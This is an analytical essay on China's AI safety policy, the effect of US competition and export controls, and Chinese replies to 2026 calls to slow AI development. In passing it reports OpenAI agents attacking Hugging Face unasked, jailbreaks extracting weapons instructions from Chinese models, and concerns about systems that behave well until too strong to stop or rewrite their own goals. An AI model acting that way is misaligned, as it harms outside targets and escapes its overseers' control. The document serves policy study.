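The record looks weakest on funding. Independent safety work in China has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The writer, who used to live in Beijing, met talented people there who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but were expected to find a "real" job eventually. China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable field. But a 2016 law puts charity under the Communist Party's leadership, and the government prefers donors to support approved causes, such as schools and poverty relief.

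ChinaTalk concludes that the main obstacle is material rather than ideological. That seems right for private donors and young researchers, so the shortage of independent safety groups is poor evidence of indifference. This explanation doesn't excuse the government or the large AI companies in the same way, because they control plenty of money and don't need a donor's permission. If a leading Chinese company published its safety budget, outsiders could compare it with the one-third share that Yao and Xue called for in 2024.

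### Optimists and sceptics

MIRI's July 2026 memo makes the optimistic case, citing Xi's call that month to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", China's signature at Bletchley, the founding of CnAISDA and warnings from several scientists. Almost every item is a statement or a signature, and none is a delayed release, a binding test or a budget. MIRI has a strong reason to look for encouraging signs, since the halt it campaigns for could hardly work without China. The memo is good evidence that Chinese leaders are willing to talk about the danger, but it can't show that anyone has acted on it.

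The sceptics have tested some of the models. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from the China Media Project, reports that the project's staff used a simple trick to get instructions for making drugs, poisons and weapons from DeepSeek and Qwen models in about five minutes. British government testers needed up to seven hours to break the safeguards of some other models. DeepSeek's own technical papers showed that its model was up to three times as easy to jailbreak as comparable ones. These results are strong evidence that the safeguards were poor, but a company can be worried about safety and still be bad at it or behind on it. DeepSeek also published the unflattering jailbreak figure itself, which counts slightly in its favour.

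Sceptics also have interests. The China Media Project studies censorship and propaganda, so it is quick to see a gap between official words and deeds, and Colville's new employer receives money from the Australian defence department. But his complaint about secrecy is easy to check, and SemiAnalysis's count supports it.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a consultancy on Chinese policy, takes a position between them. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She also thinks that a major security incident could change how Beijing handles open models, and that China's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests it would withhold information about such an incident.

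Chinese rules issued in 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026. A Chinese company that did the same would risk its reputation and perhaps its relations with the government, and its disclosure would be better evidence of concern than any of the pledges.

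## How competition with the United States shifts the priority given to safety

The risk a Chinese AI company takes by displeasing the government varies over time. Singer and Sheehan attribute this to how Chinese leaders rate their technology against America's and how well the economy is doing. When leaders feel behind, they treat AI as a source of growth and leave its developers fairly free, but they tighten control when they feel strong. If that is right, an American breakthrough can lead China to loosen its rules on AI, even if the US government doesn't intend it.

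"Control" in this account mostly means the Party's control of information and companies. More of it doesn't necessarily make an AI catastrophe less likely.

### The cycle of growth and control

Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four phases. The first ran from the State Council's AI plan to early 2020. Leaders thought China had to catch up, and the economy was growing by about 6.5 per cent a year. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, when the American share was 38 per cent. Provinces competed for companies with subsidies and research parks, and hardly any rules applied to AI.

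By the second phase, which lasted until late 2022, many in the Party believed China had largely caught up. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021. The government fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi and destroyed much of the private tutoring industry. The CAC wrote its rules on algorithms and deepfakes in the same period.

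Confidence in AI can't explain all of this, since tutoring companies had little to do with AI. Singer and Sheehan also mention Xi's campaign against inequality and the Party's centenary. The CAC might well have regulated algorithms in those years even if Chinese facial recognition had been mediocre.

The third phase began when ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, a month after the United States restricted chip sales. Economic growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent the following June. The CAC then softened its draft rules for generative AI, and the government put off a comprehensive AI law. This fits the account well, but the CAC had published its very strict draft five months after ChatGPT came out, so feeling behind didn't change the regulators' habits by itself. It probably made officials more willing to listen when scholars and companies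 objected.

Concern about catastrophic risk also grew during this phase. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and senior academics close to the government began to warn about loss of control. Officials had learned from ChatGPT that China was behind, while scientists had learned that AI was more powerful than they had thought. The cycle is therefore a better guide to how strictly the state treats developers than to how worried people are about catastrophe.

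The fourth phase began in early 2025 with DeepSeek's R1 model. Chinese technology looked strong again, but the economy was weak, and venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year. Singer and Sheehan call this the first time since 2017 that the two influences, the view of the technology and the state of the economy, had moved in opposite directions. By their own figures, though, they also diverged in the first phase, when the economy was healthy but leaders felt China was behind. Policy favoured growth then, which suggests that the view of the technology matters more than the state of the economy.

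### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy to 2030, reads mostly like a plan for growth. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The drafters wrote of "fierce international competition" and of winning the "strategic initiative". Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy, finds that the new plan emphasizes security more than the 2021 plan, which predates the main American export controls. The new plan puts much more weight on making chips and software in China.

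The plan also endorses "trigger-based regulation", which the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang explains as letting innovation go ahead and stepping in quickly when a concrete risk appears. This is a reasonable way to deal with faulty delivery robots, because the first few accidents will be small, but it is poorly suited to loss of control if, as Liu and colleagues argued in 2021, a dangerous system would behave well until it was too strong to stop.

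Officials also tightened control in 2026 by making ethics committees compulsory, restricting AI companions and proposing limits on exporting advanced AI. Singer and Sheehan's account would lead us to expect a mixture like this when technology is strong and the economy weak, but nearly any other outcome would have fitted it too. A year in which China fell further behind and the economy stayed weak would be a better test, because the account then clearly predicts looser rules.

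### How far behind Chinese developers are

Chinese AI developers were pessimistic at the start of 2026 about overtaking their American rivals. Tsinghua and Zhipu held a meeting in Beijing on 10 January, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. Asked how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years, Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said "Below 20 percent" and called even 20 per cent "very optimistic", according to John Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap might be widening. Executives blamed export controls and limited computing power, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that American computing infrastructure is 10 to 100 times as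 large as China's.

These speakers probably meant what they said, although they had a reason to sound pessimistic. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who thought they were lobbying Beijing to allow imports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips. But Zhipu had only just sold shares to the public, which gave its founder a reason not to tell new shareholders that the company was falling behind.

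In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a widely used index of model intelligence. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released new models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). The gap with American models also depends on the skill being measured. In a British and American study of hacking ability, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

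Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models in months are popular but rough. In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, and the research group Epoch AI put it at four, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Mozilla promotes open models, and it compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, although the best open models are mostly Chinese.

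By late November, Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and some estimates of the overall gap had reached nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the gap to two changes. Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, which reportedly led Z.ai to delay releases. American companies had also improved their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers.

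If the gap did widen that autumn, Singer and Sheehan's account predicts that officials would start to loosen regulation. The early signs point the other way. In November the National Development and Reform Commission, whose rise had marked the growth-first policy of 2023, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. But a few weeks are too short a time to judge, and leaders may not have accepted that China was falling behind.

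### Pressure to catch up

The pressure to catch up with the United States has mostly lowered the priority given to safety. It helped weaken the draft rules of 2023, and it makes it harder for Chinese people to argue for caution. At a meeting during the Shanghai conference of July 2025, one Chinese participant said that the new American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard to advocate safety guardrails in China. Transformer reported the remark, citing Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was in Shanghai at the time. This is only one person's complaint, but it is plausible, because an adviser who asks for restraint has to explain why China should hold back when Washington has announced that it won't.

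Some American remarks make that even harder. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", a phrase that recalled the Opium Wars, according to openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind*.

Rivalry can also draw attention to danger. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that worry about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos led China to protect its own AI more closely. A country that is some months behind also sees problems occur elsewhere first. Chinese developers read about American agents attacking outside websites before their own models were as capable of doing so. This helps only if they use the time to prepare, which a company in a hurry may not do.

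### Scarce computing power

Export controls affect safety in both directions. Several people in Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 that the controls undermine safety, because a developer short of chips has less computing power left for testing and is more likely to cut corners. They have an interest in saying this, because they want more chips. Testing a finished model also usually takes far less computing power than training it, which weakens their argument.

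A better version of the argument is that engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to Huawei's chips, which they could have spent looking for dangerous behaviour in the models. Users of the chips described them as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

On the other hand, fewer chips mean slower progress towards the most dangerous systems, which gives safety researchers more time. Scarcity also affects what officials choose to do with AI. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, Sheehan pointed out that a country with limited chips can't easily spread AI through its hospitals and factories and also run a giant AGI project. The Five-Year Plan instead has officials get more use out of the chips China has. Companies and agencies there use shared cloud services at less than half the American rate, so many chips are in small, inefficient data centres.

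The delay is smaller than one might expect from the controls. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers still trained their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. Even the first controls, in October 2022, had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with them. Nobody knew this at the time, and the controls seemed to threaten the survival of Chinese AI. Chinese officials loosened their AI rules in 2023 partly because they feared a chip shortage, which turned out to be much milder than they expected.

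The controls probably lead Chinese laboratories to take less care with each model, but they also delay the models that most need it. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the length of the delay, which by late 2026 seemed to be a matter of months.

### Fear of exclusion from international rules

Chinese officials have given safety a higher priority because they want to help write the world's AI rules, though this has placed little burden on companies. That aim was a reason for them to attend the Bletchley summit and to support CnAISDA. Their support for CnAISDA gave Chinese scientists who feared an AI catastrophe an official body to speak through.

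This influence may also be weakening. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. No major Western democracy joined, and the organisation focuses on giving developing countries training and access to AI. Now that China has its own international body, it may worry less about being left out of others, and so have less reason to take up foreign concerns about extreme risks.

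### Open models as a strategy

Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to release their models openly. Chinese users pay little for chatbots, so developers depend increasingly on customers abroad, and free models attract them. This strategy has worked well. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were open models built in China, according to Mozilla.

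The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open models. The China scholar Rogier Creemers told DW that China hopes the rest of the world will adopt its models, which would create markets for its technology and keep the country involved in the next wave of innovation. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, thinks this strategy grew out of American sanctions. From 2018 onwards, Chinese leaders concluded that they had to make key technologies at home while staying connected to researchers and customers abroad, and open models serve both aims.

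Competition lowers the priority given to safety in downloadable models, because criminals can strip out the safeguards. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Luz Ding and Mark Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

Chinese officials have begun to respond. In July, news reports said that they had discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, but later that month heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies. The thresholds for large models include 2 trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten (Shivam,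 *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). The draft would also ban exports of AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the restrictions as a proposal, although exporters already had to register.

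China's commerce ministry said its AI export controls were meant to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the controls were also meant to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

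The draft fits the experts' reason better. It leaves out technology that companies have already released openly, and the ministry promised easier licensing for open-source exports. A free download is the simplest way for a foreign criminal to get a powerful model, so a rule meant mainly to prevent misuse would restrict open releases first. The ban on exporting malicious-code tools is a safety measure, but it covers only a small part of the problem. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. Beijing would give much better evidence of concern about misuse if it blocked a company's open release on the grounds that attackers could use the model.

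Some companies acted before the rules were final. By mid-November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Alibaba had withheld the parameters of its newest flagship model. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". By withholding the parameters, Alibaba gave up some of the downloads that had made Qwen popular, which was a bigger sacrifice than making a pledge. But closed models also earn more money, and other developers had told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba was closing some of its models for business reasons.

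### An illustration with two players

A simple example with invented numbers shows how rivalry can make two countries careless even if both would prefer to be careful. Each country chooses whether to develop AI carefully or fast, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the first country's result, and the second country faces the same choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
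|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Be fast** | 3 | 2 |

If both countries are careful, each gets a payoff of 4, because they gain AI's benefits with little danger. If both move fast, each gets 2, because both risk accidents. If only one moves fast, it gets 3, and the careful one gets 0 because it falls behind.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival will be careful. Care is then worth 4*p* on average, and speed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. Care is the better choice only if 4*p* is more than *p* + 2, which means *p* must exceed two thirds. A country that puts the chance at 60 per cent expects 2.4 from care and 2.6 from speed, so it rushes, even though it would most like both sides to be careful. In this version neither side gains by rushing when its rival is careful, so trust would be enough to solve the problem.

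If each country thinks the first to build AGI will permanently dominate the other, the payoff for rushing while the rival is careful rises from 3 to 5. Rushing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from being careful for any possible *p*. Both countries therefore rush and end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Trust no longer helps, because a country that felt sure its rival would be careful would still do better by rushing.

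The difference between 3 and 5 is a matter of belief, and according to Transformer, the belief in lasting dominance was popular among American policymakers under President Biden. A larger American lead may not calm the fears that come with this belief. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

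### Whether the two countries are in a race

Many people who study Chinese policy reject the word "race" because they think the two countries have different goals. The AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan only encourages people to explore paths towards it. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies whose benefits came from wide use rather than from being first. Funding levels also suggest that the goals differ. Zhipu had raised about 2 billion dollars in total by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI. The technology analyst Selina Xu told the Center for Humane Technology that Chinese developers "aren't trying to build AGI" but are "trying to make a profit".

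If the critics are right, the table's payoff of 0 for a careful China facing a fast United States is too low. A country that mainly wants AI in its factories and clinics loses little when another country builds the most powerful model first. Suppose the payoff is 3 instead. China's expected payoff is then *p* + 3 if it is careful and *p* + 2 if it rushes, so it would do better to be careful even if it were certain that the United States would rush.

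That seems too optimistic. Chinese military writers fear American AI intensely, and they wouldn't agree that coming second would do little harm. Chorzempa finds the Five-Year Plan strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan, down to its military metaphors, such as a call to "storm heavily fortified positions". DeepSeek's founder wants to build AGI, and Sheehan says outsiders can't rule out a secret state project. A catastrophe that began in an American laboratory could also reach China, whatever Chinese officials wanted from AI.

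The table also leaves out competition within each country. Chinese companies compete fiercely with one another. More than 100 models were on show at the Shanghai conference in 2025, and far fewer a year later. A developer trying to survive might skip a month of testing to beat a domestic rival, even if there were no American companies.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the critics' best point when he calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true because people talk about it as a race. In the original table, American leaders will rush if they wrongly believe that the prize is 5. A Chinese leader who knows this, and who thinks that falling behind is worth 0, gets 2 by rushing and 0 by taking care, so China rushes too. A clear sign that China had begun to rush would be a government order to pool its scarce chips for one laboratory. Transformer found no such move by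 spring 2026.

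## Chinese replies to American calls to slow down

In the two-player example, both countries do best when both are careful. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar when he asked the leading AI companies to slow down and said he hoped China would eventually join them. He also asked Washington to keep Chinese developers behind in the meantime. The Chinese officials and state newspapers that replied mostly addressed this second request.

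Chinese replies to calls to slow down matter to the American debate. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Anyone who makes this argument needs to know what people in China have actually refused.

### What Amodei and Altman proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which had sped up progress sharply since the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

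He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones if they could find ways to verify compliance. He didn't ask anyone to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

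According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei also wanted the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted to prevent unauthorised distillation of American models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed the call to slow down.

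Amodei and Altman both went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still wanted to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

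Altman called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety methods improved. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

### The official replies

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and he called for open and inclusive development. In his reported remarks, he didn't say whether the danger is real or whether China would ever agree to slow down.

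Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had recently warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. *Китай отговори: Плашенето с AI не помага на никого*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti, reports his warning alongside the replies to Amodei, but the warning doesn't seem to be a reply itself. Chen was talking about dangers to the Chinese state, which a minister can take seriously while rejecting foreign limits on Chinese AI.

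Global Times, the nationalist Party newspaper, was the most hostile, writing that the essay looked like a "voice of reason" but was really a "Cold War script". China Daily, which writes for foreigners, accused the American executives of trying to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China Daily's editorial compared their alliance to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", but also called for China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

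Foreign commentators sometimes attributed Chinese statements to the wrong speaker. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the Cold War phrase to Xi Jinping, but Sheehan and Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) traces it to *Global Times*. The difference matters because a newspaper's insult commits the government to much less than a statement by Xi would.

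Sheehan and Zhuang argue that the official replies were overwhelmingly about how Amodei had described China, and only lightly about slowing down. The timing gives some support to this. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but no official answered them. In September, Amodei combined a similar proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, and officials replied within days. However, his essay also got more attention and came out less than two weeks before Xi met President Trump, which could also explain the replies.

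### The containment argument

Global Times wrote that Amodei's plan would curb China's AI with technological barriers, uphold American hegemony and shut China out of global governance. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The proposals would preserve an American lead.
2. They would exclude China from writing the rules.
3. They combine voluntary restraint by American companies with export controls that hold Chinese companies back whether they agree or not.
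4. Therefore their real purpose is to contain China, and the talk of danger is a pretext.

Chinese writers had made part of this case before the essay appeared. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attributed the company's campaign against Chinese AI to its fear of cheaper rivals. It cited an estimate that generating the same amount of text cost dozens of times more with Anthropic's models than with DeepSeek's. In September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

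### A lead "as large as possible"

Amodei's text supports the claim about the American lead. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", because Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than that lead.

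But slowing down uses up the lead. If American companies were six months ahead, they could spend six extra months on safety and end up level with China. A company that cared only about staying ahead would ask for export controls and carry on at full speed.

In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times report (Qi, 2026), the Chinese telecoms expert Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down." His prediction now looks too strong. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks. These delays are better evidence of the companies' sincerity than essays are, though both were fairly short and the companies reported them themselves. Anthropic also delayed partly to protect its model's parameters from theft,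 which helps it stay ahead.

Anthropic could also gain at home from a slowdown, because limits on every company would hold back its American rivals. The American critic Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. China Daily's suspicions about investors are therefore not unique to Chinese state media.

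Experts in Global Times claimed that the essay shows American anxiety about China catching up, but this is harder to support. Alberto thought the proposal was well timed because China was too far behind to threaten the American lead. If observers can attribute the same essay to both American fear and American confidence, neither explanation is very informative.

The strongest criticism of Amodei on this point is that he doesn't say how large a lead would be enough. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. She also notes that one way to widen the lead is to advance American AI through recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to restrain.

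### Who would write the rules

The claim that China would be excluded is about half right. Companies in democracies could agree on common standards before anyone consulted China, which would then receive a largely finished text. China Daily's complaint about the guest list applies to this part of the plan.

However, Amodei also proposed coordination with authoritarian governments, and said that the steps didn't have to come strictly in order. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci writes that Amodei mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits together in those talks, so a plan based on them would give China a share in writing the rules. Falcucci doubts that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger", even if the description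 was accurate.

Hajdari (2026) points out in *As the West mulls slowing AI down* that China has also built an institution without its rivals, the AI cooperation organisation it launched in July. That doesn't answer China Daily's complaint, but it shows that the United States isn't alone in starting with a group of friendly countries.

### Restraint together with export controls

The third premise is true, and Amodei repeated it in November. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down with restrictions on chips, computing power and models. The two aims are compatible, since the Americans and Soviets kept building weapons while they negotiated. But the arrangement is unequal, because American companies would help choose their own limits and might be able to relax them later, whereas a foreign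 government would decide the limits on China's chips.

Chinese advisers could reasonably ask what China would get in return. The goodwill gesture that Graylin and colleagues' Chinese contacts suggested most often was for Washington to take Chinese organisations off its trade blacklists. Amodei offers no such concession. China would benefit if the plan prevented a catastrophe, but that gives little incentive to officials who think a catastrophe is unlikely.

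Amodei's support for export controls is nevertheless poor evidence that he invented the danger, because he had already been asking for them openly, on other grounds, and didn't need a slowdown as a pretext. In July, before the slowdown essay, he asked for a ban on selling powerful chips to Chinese AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes his main reason, that authoritarian governments might use superior AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. Anthropic had also called for tighter enforcement of the controls in May, in a paper that ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticised for its unfounded assumptions.

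### A selfish motive and a real danger

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the first three premises were entirely true, because a warning that serves Amodei's interests can still be correct. His motive matters more where readers have to take his word, as with his forecast about a botnet within 6 to 12 months, which a Chinese reader has good reason to discount somewhat. But OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, whatever Amodei hoped to gain by mentioning it.

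Chinese officials have also warned of the danger themselves, which is evidence against the idea that it is an American pretext. On 14 September, the day of Guo's reply, TC260 published version 3.0 of its safety framework. The framework says that AI tends towards recursive self-improvement, and that the speed and direction of the technology "may exceed human anticipation and control", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The CAC, which has no interest in preserving an American lead, guided the drafting. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might think, according to the Greek news site Enikos' *Κίνα: Γιατί αρνείται να πατήσει «φρένο» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

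The containment argument therefore gives Chinese officials a good reason to refuse Amodei's terms, but it does little to rebut his warning, which they can consistently accept. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, similarly says the government won't accept a slowdown on American companies' terms because it doesn't want to endanger its progress in closing the gap.

Some people in China reject calls to slow down because they expect no crisis soon. Kyle Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect AI self-improvement to take off soon, and that policymakers seem to agree.

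Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection outside the government and state media. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible, much as Americans did. In conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. These conversations are evidence against the claim that China has rejected the idea outright, though they don't show how many others in that community agree.

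### The Hong Kong forum of 2 December

Two days after the November essays, some of China's best-known AI advisers discussed them publicly at a forum on AI governance that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Xie's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026), covers the speeches but doesn't mention the dispute about pace. The South China Morning Post reported that dispute. Several other outlets, including International Business Times in *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026), repeated its account, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

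Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." His phrase is close to the Party's line that failing to develop is the greatest threat. Gao argued that regulators should work on making AI trustworthy rather than hold it back over any single worry. But he supported restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal.

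Gao, who co-authored the 2021 paper on self-improving machines, made an exception that could cover many of the systems Amodei wants to put under a speed limit, because a system that builds its own successor might well give it different goals. Much depends on how regulators interpret the word "could". Restricting every system that might rewrite its goals may mean restricting most advanced agents, but waiting until a system has done so may be too late.

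Gong Ke, who heads an institute for China's AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. But companies competing for customers have vested interests too. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with constant innovation. He sees AI as an engineering system that people built, not a natural force beyond their control. He also wanted the law to require companies to report incidents.

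Aviation supports Gong's argument less than he suggests. Regulators don't certify a new airliner to carry passengers until its manufacturer has proved the design safe, a wait much like the one OpenAI proposes for AI. They can also ground a whole fleet, as China's aviation regulator did in March 2019, when it became the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, before investigators had established why two of the planes had crashed. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators could learn from each crash, and that method has the same weakness against loss of control as the Five-Year Plan's trigger-based regulation.

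Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This remark is the hardest to reconcile with Gao's position. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he also said recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, but that he preferred continuous attention to models' behaviour over slowing down. If he is right about self-improvement, Chan's explanation doesn't fit everyone, since some Chinese experts think the process has started and still oppose a general slowdown.

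Gao, Gong and Xue are influential, but they don't speak for all Chinese scientists, some of whom signed the pause letter of 2023.

### A general pace or targeted limits

The disagreement is narrower without the accusations about hegemony and authoritarianism. Gao would restrict only systems with particular dangerous properties. Amodei also wants a specific limit, on self-improvement, but he wants frontier development in general to slow down too.

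OpenAI's proposal would base its thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts text better is usually more capable overall, so it could reach a threshold before anyone had found a particular danger in it. Under Gao's approach, developers could continue until someone had reason to think the system might exceed its design or change its goals.

Targeted limits don't delay harmless systems that could help doctors or engineers. But they depend on someone identifying the dangerous systems in time, and Xue doubts that developers always can.

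An example with invented numbers shows how slowing down could reduce risk. Suppose one new model in 20 is dangerous, and tests catch four out of five dangerous models. Then one new model in 100 is dangerous but passes the tests, and the chance that ten new models include at least one of these is about 10 per cent. If developers release the ten models over four years instead of two but don't improve the tests, the chance stays the same, though any accident would come later. If researchers use the extra time to improve the tests until they catch 19 out of 20 dangerous models, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent.

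Amodei's case therefore depends on what researchers would do with the extra time. He thinks they would learn a great deal, because current models are capable enough to misbehave in informative ways. Gao could reply that researchers can do the same work without a slowdown. They can, but if models improve faster than the tests, each new model will be harder to check than the last.

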